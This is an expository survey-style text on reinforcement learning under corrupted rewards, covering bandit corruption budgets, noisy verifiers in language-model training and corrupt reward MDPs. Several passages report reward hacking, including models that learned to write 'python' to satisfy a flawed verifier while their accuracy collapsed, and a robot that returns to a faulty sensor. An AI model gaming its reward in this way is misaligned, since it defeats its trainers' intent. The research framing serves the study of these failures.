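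The agent trains a neural network, the reward critic, to predict the distribution of reports for each transition, then uses the most likely interval in place of the reported one. This lets the critic combine data from similar situations, whereas the majority vote treats each pair separately. When the number of intervals is unknown, the agent trains several critics with different numbers and compares their prediction losses. The loss rises with the number of intervals until that number is correct, then levels off. The method came first or within 5 percent of first in 44 of 48 combinations of task and noise, compared with 11 for the best earlier method. Taking the most likely interval only makes sense if the channel reports the correct interval more often than any other.

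### Deliberate errors and outliers

Sometimes the designer adds the errors on purpose. A recommender system learns from clicks, but a user may not want to reveal what they clicked on, so the user's device can flip each report with a known probability before sending it. Under local differential privacy at level ε, no report may be more than exp(ε) times as likely under one true value as under the other. For binary rewards, a flip probability of 1/(1 + exp(ε)) in both directions meets this condition. At ε = 1, the device flips about 27 percent of reports, and the learner needs about 4.7 times as many samples as it would without the flips. At the much stricter level of ε = 0.1, it needs about 400 times as many.

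Gajane, Urvoy and Kaufmann (2018) study this problem in *Corrupt Bandits for Preserving Local Privacy*. Each arm has a known function that maps its mean reward to its mean feedback. The learner sees only the feedback, but regret is measured in rewards. Their algorithm, KLUCB-CF, builds a confidence bound for the mean feedback and converts it into a bound on the mean reward. Because the conversion is specific to each arm, the algorithm also handles error rates that differ between arms. Its regret remains logarithmic in T, with a constant that grows as the feedback becomes less informative.

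A flipped binary reward is still 0 or 1, but other errors can be arbitrarily large. If a faulty meter reports a payment of 1,000 from machine B in one percent of rounds, B's average rises from 0.4 to about 10.4. Basu, Maillard and Mathieu (2022) address such outliers in *Bandits Corrupted by Nature*. In their model, with probability α below 1/2, the learner sees a reward drawn from an arbitrary, possibly unbounded distribution instead of the arm's own. Their algorithm, HubUCB, replaces the average with Huber's estimator, which treats payments near the center much as an average does but limits the influence of distant ones.

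A robust estimator cannot help when the false payments look ordinary. Suppose machines A and B pay 1 with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 and otherwise pay 0, and each payment is replaced with probability α = 0.2, always by 0 on A and by 1 on B. The observed means are then 0.48 and 0.52, and the data are exactly what two uncorrupted machines with those means would produce. For 0/1 payments with a gap of 0.2 between the true means, the better machine is guaranteed the higher observed mean only if α is below 1/6. This assumes that the contamination does not depend on what the learner does. An adversary who watches the learner and picks the rounds to corrupt is harder to defend against.

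### Noisy verifiers in language-model training

The confusion matrix is now also used in training language models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several answers to a problem, a verifier marks each one 1 or 0, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. The verifier may compare the answer with a key, run a program against unit tests, or be another language model. The verifier's false-negative rate is e₊ and its false-positive rate is e₋.

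In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out that J = 1 − e₊ − e₋, as defined in this literature, is the determinant of the confusion matrix. They cite a comparison on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, in which a rule-based checker had a false-negative rate of 10.4 percent and no false positives, while a language-model judge had a false-negative rate of 16.2 percent and a false-positive rate of 33.6 percent. J was therefore about 0.90 for the checker and 0.50 for the judge, so by the 1/J² rule the judge would need about three times as many samples.

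Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, treat the possible answers to a problem as the arms of a bandit. They analyze GRPO, a common training method that subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If p is the probability of a wrong answer, their simplest equation for its change over time is

dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the step size and σ the standard deviation of the observed reward. If J is positive, wrong answers die out, however noisy the verifier. If J is zero the model drifts, and if J is negative the wrong answers take over. Noise would then affect only the speed of learning and not its result. The equation follows the average update and leaves out sampling noise, so the slowdown is of order 1/J and not 1/J².

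They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems with randomly flipped rewards. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (*Noise-corrected GRPO*, 2025) flipped rewards while training small models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Lv, Xie and colleagues (*The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, 2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems and reversed the reward for every answer to a randomly chosen share of the questions. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, 2026) ran a similar experiment with Qwen3 8B and 374 short programming problems. The scores below are percentages, measured without injected errors.

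| Study | False positives | False negatives | J | Score | Score after clean training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rad and colleagues | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6 | 20.8 |
| | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0 | 20.8 |
| | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6 | 20.8 |
| | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4 | 20.8 |
| | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 20.8 |
| El Mansouri and colleagues, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 69.4 | 74.3 |
| | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 48.4 | 74.3 |
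| Lv and colleagues, peak score | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 72.0 | 75.9 |
| Plesner and colleagues | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 87.0 | 89.0 |

The sign of J predicts well whether training raises or lowers accuracy. Qwen2.5-3B started at about 12.8 percent accuracy, barely moved at J = 0 and collapsed when J was slightly negative. But J alone does not determine how much harm the errors do. At J = 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives, and the equation suggests why. When most answers are wrong, a verifier that only misses correct ones gives few rewards, so σ is small and each reward has a larger effect. At the starting accuracy, the equation predicts progress more than twice as fast with false negatives alone as with false positives alone.

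The claim that noise only slows training has weaker support. The experiment by Rad and colleagues ended after two passes through the data, with the noisy runs still behind. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested the claim directly on GSM8K with two Qwen2.5 models. The gap in accuracy persisted even when more compute was spent on sampling more answers per problem. Theory also predicts a lasting loss of accuracy when training includes a KL penalty, a common term that keeps the model close to its starting point. Noise weakens the reward but not the penalty, and El Mansouri and colleagues prove that the model then settles at a strictly lower accuracy.

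Their remedy uses the same corrected rewards as before. GRPO rescales the rewards in each group, which would cancel the correction, so they also change the rescaling. In the variant that only subtracts the group's average, the correction is equivalent to dividing the reward signal by J, which restores its strength against the penalty. With a false-positive rate of 0.1 and a false-negative rate of 0.2, the correction raised Qwen3-0.6B from 69.4 to 71.2 percent. It raised Llama-3.2-1B from 59.8 to 71.0 percent, above the 65.7 percent the model reached with clean rewards, so removing the errors cannot fully explain the gain. With a real reward model that rejected about 39 percent of correct answers and accepted 2 percent of wrong ones, the correction raised Llama-3.2-1B from 52.5 to 59.2 percent.

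The effect of random errors also depends on whether they flip the rewards of individual answers or of whole groups. Flipping a whole group's rewards exactly reverses the update for that problem, so with flip probability q the average update is 1 − 2q times the clean one. Flipping individual rewards also distorts the group's average and spread. Lv and colleagues argue that individual flips only slow training. In Plesner and colleagues' experiments, however, flipping the rewards of 10 percent of individual answers lowered the best score from 90.0 to 86.4, while flipping those of 10 percent of whole groups lowered it only to 89.1. The result for individual flips rests on two runs.

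Tolerance for errors depends largely on the model, so the table does not establish a general tolerance of 30 or 40 percent. Gupta and Joshi note that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30 percent flips in the study by Lv and colleagues, although J was still 0.4. Scores on MATH-500 can also rise even when the reward carries no information. Completely random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, but did little for Llama models. One disputed explanation is memorization, since the Qwen model could reconstruct more than half of the benchmark's problems from the first 60 percent of their text. Lv and colleagues reached 70.2 percent by rewarding phrases such as "First I need to" without checking any answers.

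All these rates also refer to errors the model cannot predict. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models on decimal sums and found that random false positives or false negatives at rates of up to 50 percent mainly delayed learning. When the verifier instead accepted every answer that contained the word "python", the models learned to write the word and their accuracy fell almost to zero.

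## Reward altered by an adversary with a limited budget

Random errors affect all rounds alike, but an adversary who watches the learner can save its changes for the rounds where they do most harm. A theory of hostile errors therefore has to limit their total size, not just how often they occur. In 2018 Lykouris and colleagues introduced the standard model of this kind. One of their examples is click fraud, in which a bot repeatedly runs searches that bring up an advert and never clicks on it, so that the advert looks unpopular. The disturbance need not be malicious. Building work next door can lower a restaurant's ratings for a few months but, like click fraud, it leaves most of the data sound.

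Each round of the model has four steps.

1. The learner chooses a probability for each of the K arms.
2. Each arm a produces a reward r*_t(a), drawn from that arm's fixed distribution.
3. The adversary replaces these rewards with r̂_t(a), also between 0 and 1. It knows the rewards, the learner's probabilities and everything that happened in earlier rounds.
4. The learner draws an arm a_t from its probabilities and receives r̂_t(a_t).

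When the adversary acts, it does not yet know which arm the learner will draw. The corruption budget C limits the total change:

C = Σ_t max over a of |r̂_t(a) − r*_t(a)|.

Only the largest change to any arm's reward in a round counts toward the budget C, so changing rewards from 1 to 0 uses one unit whether the adversary does it to one arm or to all of them. The model is an ordinary stochastic bandit when C = 0, and when C equals the number of rounds T, the adversary can set every reward, as in an adversarial bandit. The learner does not know C, and the aim is a regret bound that is close to logarithmic in T when C is zero and worsens gradually as C grows.

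### How a few early changes defeat elimination

Active arm elimination makes its irreversible decisions early, on little data. Take machines A and B again, which pay 1 with probability 0.6 and 0.4, and suppose that an adversary makes A appear to pay nothing at the start. With T = 100,000, the interval for A falls below the interval for B once the radius is under 0.2, after about 576 pulls of each machine. The algorithm pulls the machines in a fixed order, so the adversary knows when A's turn comes and changes payments only then. About 60 percent of A's 576 payments would have been 1, so the total change is about 345. The algorithm then drops A for good and plays B to the end, for a regret of about 19,900 instead of 461.

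In a hundred million rounds, the adversary can carry out the same deception by changing the rewards by a total of only about 553, and the regret is nearly 20 million. The total change required grows as log T, while the learner's regret grows as T. Later rewards cannot correct the mistake, because the algorithm never pulls A again. UCB has the same weakness because it also relies on a few early observations. EXP3 does not, but its regret bound is of order √T even when nobody alters the rewards.

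A learner that knows an upper limit on C can protect itself by widening its intervals. A total change of C shifts the average of n pulls by at most C/n, so adding C/n to every radius keeps the best arm in play. Lykouris and colleagues prove that elimination with these intervals has regret of order

Σ (log(KT/δ) + C) / Δ(a)

with probability at least 1 − δ, where the sum runs over the worse arms. The drawback is that the learner pays for the protection whether or not it needs it. With C = 345, the intervals for A and B separate only after about 7,650 pulls of each machine, and the regret rises from 461 to about 1,530 even if the adversary never alters a reward.

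### The multi-layer elimination race

To avoid this, Lykouris and colleagues first run two copies of the elimination algorithm. In each round, the slow copy makes the move with probability 1/C, and otherwise the fast copy does. The adversary has to fix its changes before the learner draws the copy, so the slow copy receives on average 1/C of the total change, which is at most one unit. With probability at least 1 − δ, it receives at most ln(1/δ) + 3 units while it is exploring, however the adversary adapts. Slightly wider confidence intervals are enough to account for that much change, and their width does not depend on C.

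The fast copy has no such protection, so it also drops every arm that the slow copy drops. If this leaves the fast copy with no arms, the learner plays any arm that the slow copy has not dropped.

This version needs to know C to set the probability 1/C. The full algorithm, the multi-layer active arm elimination race, handles every value of C at once by running about log₂ T copies, called layers. Layer ℓ chooses the arm with probability 2^(−ℓ), so each layer is half as fast as the one before it and receives half as much corruption. Any layer with 2^ℓ ≥ C receives at most one unit of corruption on average. When a layer drops an arm, all faster layers drop it too. Early on, the learner mostly follows the fast layers, and the slower layers confirm or overturn those choices as they finish.

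Suppose T is 100 million, C is 553, and the fast layers have wrongly dropped machine A. Layer 10 moves about once in 1,024 rounds and receives about half a unit of corruption. If δ is 0.01, it needs about 3,400 pulls of each machine to tell them apart, which takes about seven million rounds. If the learner played B throughout, it would lose about 1.4 million, compared with almost 20 million for plain elimination. At shorter horizons, the robust layer may not move often enough to tell the machines apart. With 100,000 rounds and C = 345, the first sufficiently robust layer is layer 9, which moves only about 195 times.

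With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of the race is of order

Σ [K C log(KT/δ) + log T] · log(KT/δ) / Δ(a).

Without corruption, this bound is worse than UCB's by a factor of about log T. The factor C appears because the first robust layer runs only about once every C rounds, and the faster layers may play a bad arm until that layer finishes.

Some growth in regret with C is unavoidable. Lykouris and colleagues prove that any algorithm with logarithmic pseudo-regret on every uncorrupted two-armed problem has regret of order C, with constant probability, on some corrupted problem. The proof starts with an uncorrupted problem in which arm 1 is worse by Δ. Logarithmic regret allows only about log T / Δ² pulls of arm 1. Dividing the rounds into stretches that each run from some round C to round 3C gives about log T stretches, so in at least one of them the algorithm pulls arm 1 only a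 constant number of times on average.

Next suppose that arm 1 is really better by Δ, but an adversary makes it look worse until round C. Until then, the algorithm receives the same data as in the clean problem. With constant probability, the few later pulls of arm 1 do not reveal the difference, and the algorithm keeps playing arm 2 until round 3C. Measured in the altered rewards, the algorithm gains at most about 1.1ΔC relative to arm 1 up to round C, then loses at least about 1.9ΔC relative to it by round 3C.

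### From a factor of C to an added C

In the bound for the race, C multiplies 1/Δ, so a little corruption raises the bound a lot when the arms are close. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) replaced the product with a sum. Its algorithm, BARBAR ("Bandit Algorithm with Robustness: Bad Arms get Recourse"), never drops an arm permanently.

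BARBAR works in epochs, and epoch m lasts at least on the order of 4^m rounds. At the end of each epoch it estimates every arm's gap from that epoch's rewards alone. In the next epoch it draws each arm with probability proportional to 1/(estimated gap)². An arm with an estimated gap of 0.5 therefore gets a hundredth as many pulls as one with an estimated gap of 0.05. Because it still gets some pulls, a good arm whose gap was overestimated can get a smaller estimate in a later epoch.

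If the adversary makes a total change of C_m in an epoch of N rounds, it shifts each arm's average by at most about 2C_m/N. To spoil a long epoch it must therefore spend in proportion to the epoch's length, and the damage fades quickly, because the algorithm discards old rewards. Adding up the damage gives a regret of order

K C + Σ (log T / Δ(a)) · log((K/δ) log T)

with probability at least 1 − δ. When all gaps are about √(K/T), which is the hardest case for a learner, BARBAR tolerates a budget of about √(T/K) with almost no loss. With ten arms and ten million rounds, that is about 1,000 units. The guarantee for the race already deteriorates at a single unit and is worthless at 1,000. According to *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026), the additive form has since become the standard benchmark.

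BARBAR's regret can actually include the factor K. Suppose one arm always gives a reward of 1 and the others always give 0, and the adversary uses C units of its budget to reduce the good arm's reward to 0 for a whole epoch. In the next epoch all arms look equally good, so the algorithm pulls each of them about C times and loses about (K − 1)C in reward.

Knowing more about the adversary can make the problem easier. If the adversary alters rewards only during an initial period, even one of unknown length, the learner can restart elimination from scratch at rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Gupta and colleagues show that this adds only about C to the usual regret, ignoring logarithmic factors.

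### The square root of C

The next improvement looks much larger. In *Tsallis-INF* (2021), Zimmert and Seldin analysed a follow-the-regularized-leader algorithm. Algorithms in this family, which includes EXP3, choose the probabilities that best balance low estimated past loss against a penalty for concentrating on a few arms. Their regret bound with corruption is of order R₀ + √(C R₀), where R₀ = K log T / Δ is the usual order of regret without corruption. In *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems* (2021), Ito proved a lower bound that matches it except for logarithmic factors. For the easier problem where the learner sees the losses of all arms after each round, Ito proved upper and lower bounds of this form that differ only by a constant.

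The square root follows from two inequalities. Let R be the pseudo-regret and P the expected number of pulls of arms other than the best one, each of which is worse by at least Δ. Without corruption R would be at least ΔP, and corruption can lower it by an amount of order C. Leaving out the constant, R ≥ ΔP − C. The algorithm, for its part, guarantees R ≤ √(A P) for some number A. The first inequality gives P ≤ (R + C)/Δ, and putting this into the second gives

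R² ≤ (A/Δ)(R + C), and hence R ≤ A/Δ + √(C A/Δ).

For Tsallis-INF, A is of order K log T.

With two arms, a gap of 0.2, a hundred million rounds and C = 10,000, R₀ is about 184 and the corruption term is about 1,360, ignoring constants. The corruption term is much smaller than C, which seems to contradict the linear lower bound.

### Regret in corrupted and in uncorrupted reward

The explanation lies mostly in which reward the regret counts. Once an adversary has altered the rewards, there are two candidates:

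regret in r̂ = max over a of Σ r̂_t(a) − Σ r̂_t(a_t),

regret in r* = max over a of Σ r*_t(a) − Σ r*_t(a_t).

Ito's square-root bound applies to regret measured in r̂. The adversary can change the total reward of any one arm by at most C and the learner's own total by at most C, so regret in r* differs from regret in r̂ by at most 2C. A bound of R₀ + √(C R₀) in r̂ becomes R₀ + √(C R₀) + 2C in r*, which is of order R₀ + C. For C = 10,000, the 2C term alone is 20,000. The bound in r* still improves on BARBAR's because C is no longer multiplied by K, but only for pseudo-regret.

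Gupta and colleagues give an example in which the two measures differ. One arm always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0. In each of the first 2C rounds, the adversary swaps the two rewards with probability 1/2. This uses about C units of its budget and makes each arm give a reward of 1 half the time, so no algorithm can tell the arms apart during these rounds. A learner that guesses picks the better arm in about half of them.

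| First 2C rounds, on average | Total of the better arm | Total of the learner | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted in r* | 2C | C | C |
| Counted in r̂ | C | C | 0 |

No algorithm can therefore avoid a loss of order C in r*, even if it knows C in advance. The learner has lost nothing in r̂, because the arm that should have been better did not give more reward. EXP3 can guarantee regret of order √T in r̂ at every level of corruption for the same reason. In this example, its gains in the rounds with a swap offset its losses in the rounds without one.

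The lower bound of Lykouris and colleagues is linear in C even though it measures regret in r̂, because it applies to single runs, where the loss is of order C with constant probability. Ito's bound is on pseudo-regret, which averages over runs, so good runs offset bad ones. In the two-armed construction, a learner that quickly notices the switch at round C ends up ahead of arm 1 by about ΔC, because it played the other arm while that arm gave more reward. So an algorithm can have a loss of order C in a sizable share of runs while its pseudo-regret grows only as √C.

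The right measure of regret depends on what the adversary altered. If the restaurant really is less pleasant during the building work, the low ratings reflect real experiences and should count, but fake reviews should not. Ito makes the same distinction between corruption of the outcomes themselves and corruption of the learner's observations only. For click fraud and fake reviews, Gupta and colleagues argue that regret in r̂ is the wrong measure, because the goal is to do well on the genuine rewards. A user who doubts whether the reward is right needs the regret in r*, so the improvement from C to √C does not help that user.

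### Adversaries who see the chosen arm

The dilution in the slow layers and the random draws in BARBAR both depend on the adversary acting before the learner draws an arm. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, reverse the order. The adversary first sees which arm the learner has pulled and what it paid, and then decides what the learner will observe. The budget now counts only changes to the pulled arm:

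C = Σ_t |r̂_t(a_t) − r*_t(a_t)|.

An adversary who alters the reward after seeing which arm the learner pulled is much stronger than one who acts first. To keep one arm looking bad, it uses its budget only in the rounds when the learner pulls that arm, whereas an adversary who acts first has to use its budget in every round. Randomizing no longer protects the learner, because the adversary sees which arm was chosen before it acts.

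Wang and colleagues prove that every algorithm can now suffer regret of order KC. To see why, suppose one arm always pays 1 and the others 0. With a budget of C, the adversary can make the good arm pay 0 for its first C pulls. The learner may therefore have to pull most of the arms about C times before it finds the good one. If the learner knows C, elimination with the wider intervals has regret of order KC plus the sum of log T / Δ over the worse arms, which is essentially optimal.

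Regret is much worse when the algorithm does not know C. If an algorithm has regret R_T without corruption, an adversary with a budget of order R_T can force it into linear regret, so a bound of the form T^α + C^β is possible only if β is at least 1/α. An algorithm with √T regret on clean data must therefore have a corruption term of at least order C². Wang and colleagues give an algorithm with regret of order √(KT) + KC², up to logarithmic factors. Over a million rounds, 1,000 units of corruption are enough to make this guarantee worthless. Against an adversary who acts before the algorithm chooses, the same 1,000 units add regret of order 1,000.

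By this argument, the algorithms with the lowest regret on clean data can also be misled with the smallest changes to the rewards, and research on attacks supports this. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (2018), by Jun and colleagues, shows that a total change of order log T can make standard algorithms, including UCB, pull an arm of the attacker's choosing in almost every round. For UCB, a total change of order √(log T) can be enough. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* (2020), by Zuo, proves that no attack on UCB can reduce this total by more than constant and log log T factors. For a hundred million rounds, log T is about 18 and its square root about 4, though the actual change needed also depends on the number of arms, the gaps and the noise.

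### Linear bandits

When there are too many arms to try each one, the learner can use a linear bandit, in which each arm's mean reward is a weighted sum of d features. In the adversarial version, the weights may change from round to round. If an adversary also corrupts the rewards, the learner may observe a reward that differs from that round's true reward.

It also matters here whether the adversary acts before or after the learner chooses an action. Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2024) show in *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* that there is an equivalent way to describe this difference. The adversary always plans its changes in advance, and C counts either the largest change to any action or only the change to the chosen one. They also prove that a learner must randomize to benefit from facing the weaker adversary, which acts first, because the adversary can predict what a deterministic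 learner will choose.

The best known bounds, which all match lower bounds except for logarithmic factors, are as follows.

| True weights | Adversary acts | Regret | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Before the draw | d√T + √d C | Liu and colleagues |
| Fixed | After the draw | d√T + dC | He and colleagues, 2022 |
| Changing | Before the draw | d√T + √d C | Liu and colleagues |
| Changing | After the draw | d√T + dC | Di and Gu |

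Liu and colleagues had reached a regret bound of √(d³T) + dC for this case and left open whether the first term could be smaller. In October 2026, Di and Gu showed that it could in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*. With d = 100 features and T = 100 million rounds, the first term falls from ten million to one million.

The obstacle was that the learner, like EXP3, divides what it observes by the probability of the action it drew. If that probability is 0.01, changing the observation by one unit shifts the estimate by 100. An adversary who acts before the draw cannot exploit this, since the learner rarely draws such an action, but one who acts afterward can wait for the rounds when it does. Di and Gu replace the division with an estimator whose sensitivity depends on a separate number for each action, which the algorithm computes together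 with the probabilities and never decreases. Their algorithm has to be given C, and there is still no efficient algorithm for general action sets, because theirs works through a list of actions whose length grows exponentially with d.

If the learner does not know C, it faces the same trade-off as in ordinary bandits. *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (2026) extends a result by He and colleagues to Gaussian noise. It shows that when the adversary acts after the draw, corruption of order R_T/d can force linear regret on a learner whose regret without corruption is at most R_T. An adversary who commits before the draw is easier to handle. For such an adversary, *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (2026) obtains regret of d√T + d^(3/2) C without knowledge of C, even when the available actions change from round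 to round according to a Markov chain.

In *Best-of-Both-Worlds FTRL for Linear Bandits* (November 2026), Zhao and Tan study how far the √C dependence extends to linear bandits. As in Ito's paper, corruption changes the losses themselves. In a linear bandit, pulling one action can reveal a lot about others, so the regret from learning which action is best can be far lower than the smallest gap Δ suggests. They write c* for that regret per unit of log T. Their algorithm's regret bound has a main term of order c* log K log T and a corruption term that grows as √C.

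Zhao and Tan show that a corruption term of √(c*C) is not achievable in general. They construct problems in which c* stays bounded while Δ is arbitrarily small, and every learner has regret of at least order √(C/Δ) once T is large enough. Disguising a small gap takes little corruption, even when the gap would have been easy to detect in clean data. For some infinite action sets, no learner can keep the corruption term to order √C. They describe one such set in the plane, for which a budget of about √T forces regret of order C^(2/3).

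### Corruption in Markov decision processes

In an MDP, the adversary can alter the transitions as well as the rewards. *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2019) gave the first guarantees for this setting. The learner plays episodes of fixed length H, and C is the number of episodes in which the adversary replaces the rewards and transition probabilities with its own. The paper's examples include clinical trials in which some patients do not follow their prescriptions.

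Methods from bandits do not transfer directly. An adversary can easily mislead optimistic algorithms such as UCB. Elimination is more robust but explores too passively, and its regret can grow exponentially with H. The 2019 algorithm combines the two and runs copies with different tolerance for corruption, as in the bandit race. With S states, A actions and T steps in total, its regret is of order

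(C + 1) · [min(√(SAT), G) + AS(C + S)],

where G measures how hard the actions are to tell apart, and the formula leaves out factors of H and logarithms. The bound contains both C√T and C², so it is useful only if C is well below √T.

Chen, Du and Jamieson (2021), in *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, removed the product of C and √T. They treat every policy as an arm and sample the policies much as BARBAR samples arms, at a computational cost that makes the method impractical. They also keep separate budgets, C_r for rewards and C_p for transitions. If T now counts episodes, their bound is of order

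min(√T, G′) + (1 + C_p)(C_p + C_r),

where G′ measures how hard the policies are to tell apart. When the adversary alters only rewards, C_p is zero and the corruption term is just C_r. The quadratic term therefore comes from the transitions. Against an adversary who sees the learner's policy and actions first, the bound is √T + (C_p + C_r)².

Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021), in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, then reached

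min(1/Δ, √T) + C

for corruption of both kinds, where Δ is the gap between the best policy and the second best. Their learner does not need to know C. It runs several base algorithms, each of which assumes a different amount of corruption, and divides the episodes among them so that a wrong assumption does not cost too much. The dependence on C and T is optimal in the worst case.

The entries below compare the bounds for a million episodes, ignoring all other factors. They are only orders of magnitude, partly because the 2019 paper counts corrupted episodes while the later papers add up the sizes of the changes.

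| Bound | C = 100 | C = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Lykouris and colleagues (2019): C√T + C² | 110,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Chen and colleagues, transitions altered: √T + C² | 11,000 | 1,001,000 |
| Chen and colleagues, only rewards altered: √T + C | 1,100 | 2,000 |
| Wei and colleagues: √T + C | 1,100 | 2,000 |

If the total reward of an episode lies between 0 and 1, the regret over a million episodes cannot exceed one million, so a bound above that gives no information.

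Chen and colleagues and Wei and colleagues both measure regret in the uncorrupted MDP, so the linear dependence on C in their bounds is unavoidable. Wei and colleagues also cite a bound by Jin and colleagues for corruption of rewards alone, which has the familiar form G + √(GC). That bound uses the other definition of regret, and it becomes G + C when regret is measured in uncorrupted reward.

### When the reward is wrong in every round

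All these guarantees depend on the adversary running out of budget. If the reward of some arm is wrong by ε in every round, then C = εT, and a bound such as log T + C is linear in T. C stays below √T only if the error per round is smaller than 1/√T, which is 0.001 over a million rounds and 0.0001 over a hundred million, so any fixed error eventually exceeds the limit.

The linear bound still holds, but it is no better than what an unprotected learner already achieves. Suppose the observed mean of every arm is within ε of its true mean. In the worst case, the best arm looks ε worse than it is and another arm looks ε better. A learner that trusts r̂ and settles on the arm that looks best therefore loses at most 2ε per round, or 2C in total. If 2ε is smaller than every gap, the arms still appear in the right order and the learner needs no protection. If 2ε is larger than some gap, the errors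 can put a worse arm first, and no algorithm can distinguish this from a problem without corruption in which that arm is the best.

In the example of the two adverts, the learner was rewarded for clicks while the company wanted purchases. The mean reward was wrong by 0.08 for advert A and by 0.03 for advert B, so C is at least about 0.08T, or 800,000 over ten million rounds. The purchase regret cannot exceed 0.03T, or 300,000, even if the learner shows the wrong advert every time, so a regret bound with a corruption term of order C is useless here.

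This limit appears in the literature, usually as a side remark. Gupta and colleagues note that an adversary who contaminates each round independently with probability η shifts the means by up to η, and the regret bound gains a term ηT. Liu and colleagues and Wei and colleagues both connect corruption to function-class misspecification, where the usual measure is T times the largest error. This gives the same kind of linear term as the bound for misspecified linear bandits.

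The remedies fail against a persistent error for a related reason. The slow layers in the race rely on the adversary running out of budget, and BARBAR discards old epochs on the assumption that later ones will be cleaner, but a persistent error is the same in every layer and every epoch. In CoastRunners, the targets in the lagoon gave the same misplaced points on every lap, so later laps were no cleaner than earlier ones.

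Even an error confined to one place can use up the budget. The house robot whose sensor short-circuits in the shower would receive few wrong rewards if it moved around at random. But a robot that learns from its rewards keeps returning to the shower, and the total error grows with every step it spends there.

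## When wrong rewards are tied to particular states

A corruption budget can't account for the robot in the shower, because the robot's sensor gives the same false reading on every visit. In 2017 Everitt and colleagues introduced the corrupt reward MDP (CRMDP) to model errors of this kind. It ties each error to a state and doesn't limit how often the error occurs.

A CRMDP is a tuple ⟨S, A, R, T, r*, c⟩. The first five parts are an ordinary MDP: finite sets of states S, actions A and possible rewards R between 0 and 1, the transition probabilities T, and a true reward function r*, which gives each state a reward. The sixth is the corruption function c, which determines what the agent sees:

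r̂(s) = c_s(r*(s)).

The corruption function c_s turns every true reward into 1 when the agent is in the shower, but leaves the reward unchanged in a room where the sensor works. The agent observes the state and the reported reward r̂, but knows neither the true reward r* nor the corruption function c. Since c is fixed, the agent gets the same reading each time it returns to a state, so averaging the readings does not remove the corruption.

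Regret counts true reward only. If G*(π) is the expected total of r* that policy π collects in t steps, then

Reg(π) = max over π′ of G*(π′) − G*(π).

The agent knows only that its environment belongs to some class of CRMDPs. Its worst-case regret is its highest regret in any environment in that class.

Everitt and colleagues tested Q-learning and a softmax version of it on a small grid. One tile showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0, a goal tile gave 0.9, and empty tiles gave 0.1. After a million steps, Q-learning averaged an observed reward of 0.923 but a true reward of 0.0085. An agent that went to the goal and stayed there would have averaged almost 0.9. With four goal tiles, Q-learning's average true reward was still only 0.0092. The softmax version, which favors the action that looks best but sometimes picks others, averaged a true reward of 0.035 with one goal tile and 0.111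 with four.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

These learners trusted the rewards they observed. Everitt and colleagues prove that distrusting them doesn't help much if the reward could be wrong in any way at all. Suppose the possible rewards are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, and the class of problems contains every true reward function and every corruption function. Then the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half that of the worst policy.

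The proof pairs each environment with a twin.

1. Take any environment with true reward r* and corruption function c. Its twin has the same transitions, the true reward 1 − r*, and a corruption function that first turns x into 1 − x and then applies c.
2. In the twin, the agent sees c_s(1 − (1 − r*(s))) = c_s(r*(s)), which is what it sees in the original. It therefore behaves in the same way in both.
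3. On every step, the two true rewards add up to 1. If the policy collects G in the original over t steps, it collects t − G in the twin.
4. Let M be the highest and m the lowest total that any policy can collect in the original. The highest total in the twin is then t − m.
5. The policy's regret is M − G in the original and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m in the twin. These add up to M − m, so one of them is at least (M − m)/2.
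6. M − m is the regret of the worst policy in the original. Choosing the environment where it is largest gives the theorem.

Two states are enough to illustrate this. The robot can stand in the shower, where the observed reward r̂ is 1, or bake cakes in the kitchen, where r̂ is 0. Either both observed rewards are correct, or they are reversed and the true reward is 0 in the shower and 1 in the kitchen.

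| Share of time in the shower | Regret per step if the readings are right | Regret per step if they are reversed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 1 |
| Half | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| None | 1 | 0 |

The best the robot can do in the worst case is to split its time evenly, which it could do without a reward sensor.

With more than two states, the worst-case regret can be higher than the theorem's factor of one half suggests. Suppose the agent can stay in any of n states and the channel reports 0 everywhere. Some state then gets at most 1/n of the agent's time. If the true reward is 1 in that state and 0 in all others, the regret per step is at least 1 − 1/n, or 0.9 for ten states. An agent that picks a state at random and stays there never has a higher expected regret than that, so no policy beats random choice in the worst case.

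Everitt and colleagues call their theorem unsurprising, because if the class includes every corruption function, nothing connects the observed reward r̂ to the true reward r*. They take the theorem as a reason to spell out what that connection might be.

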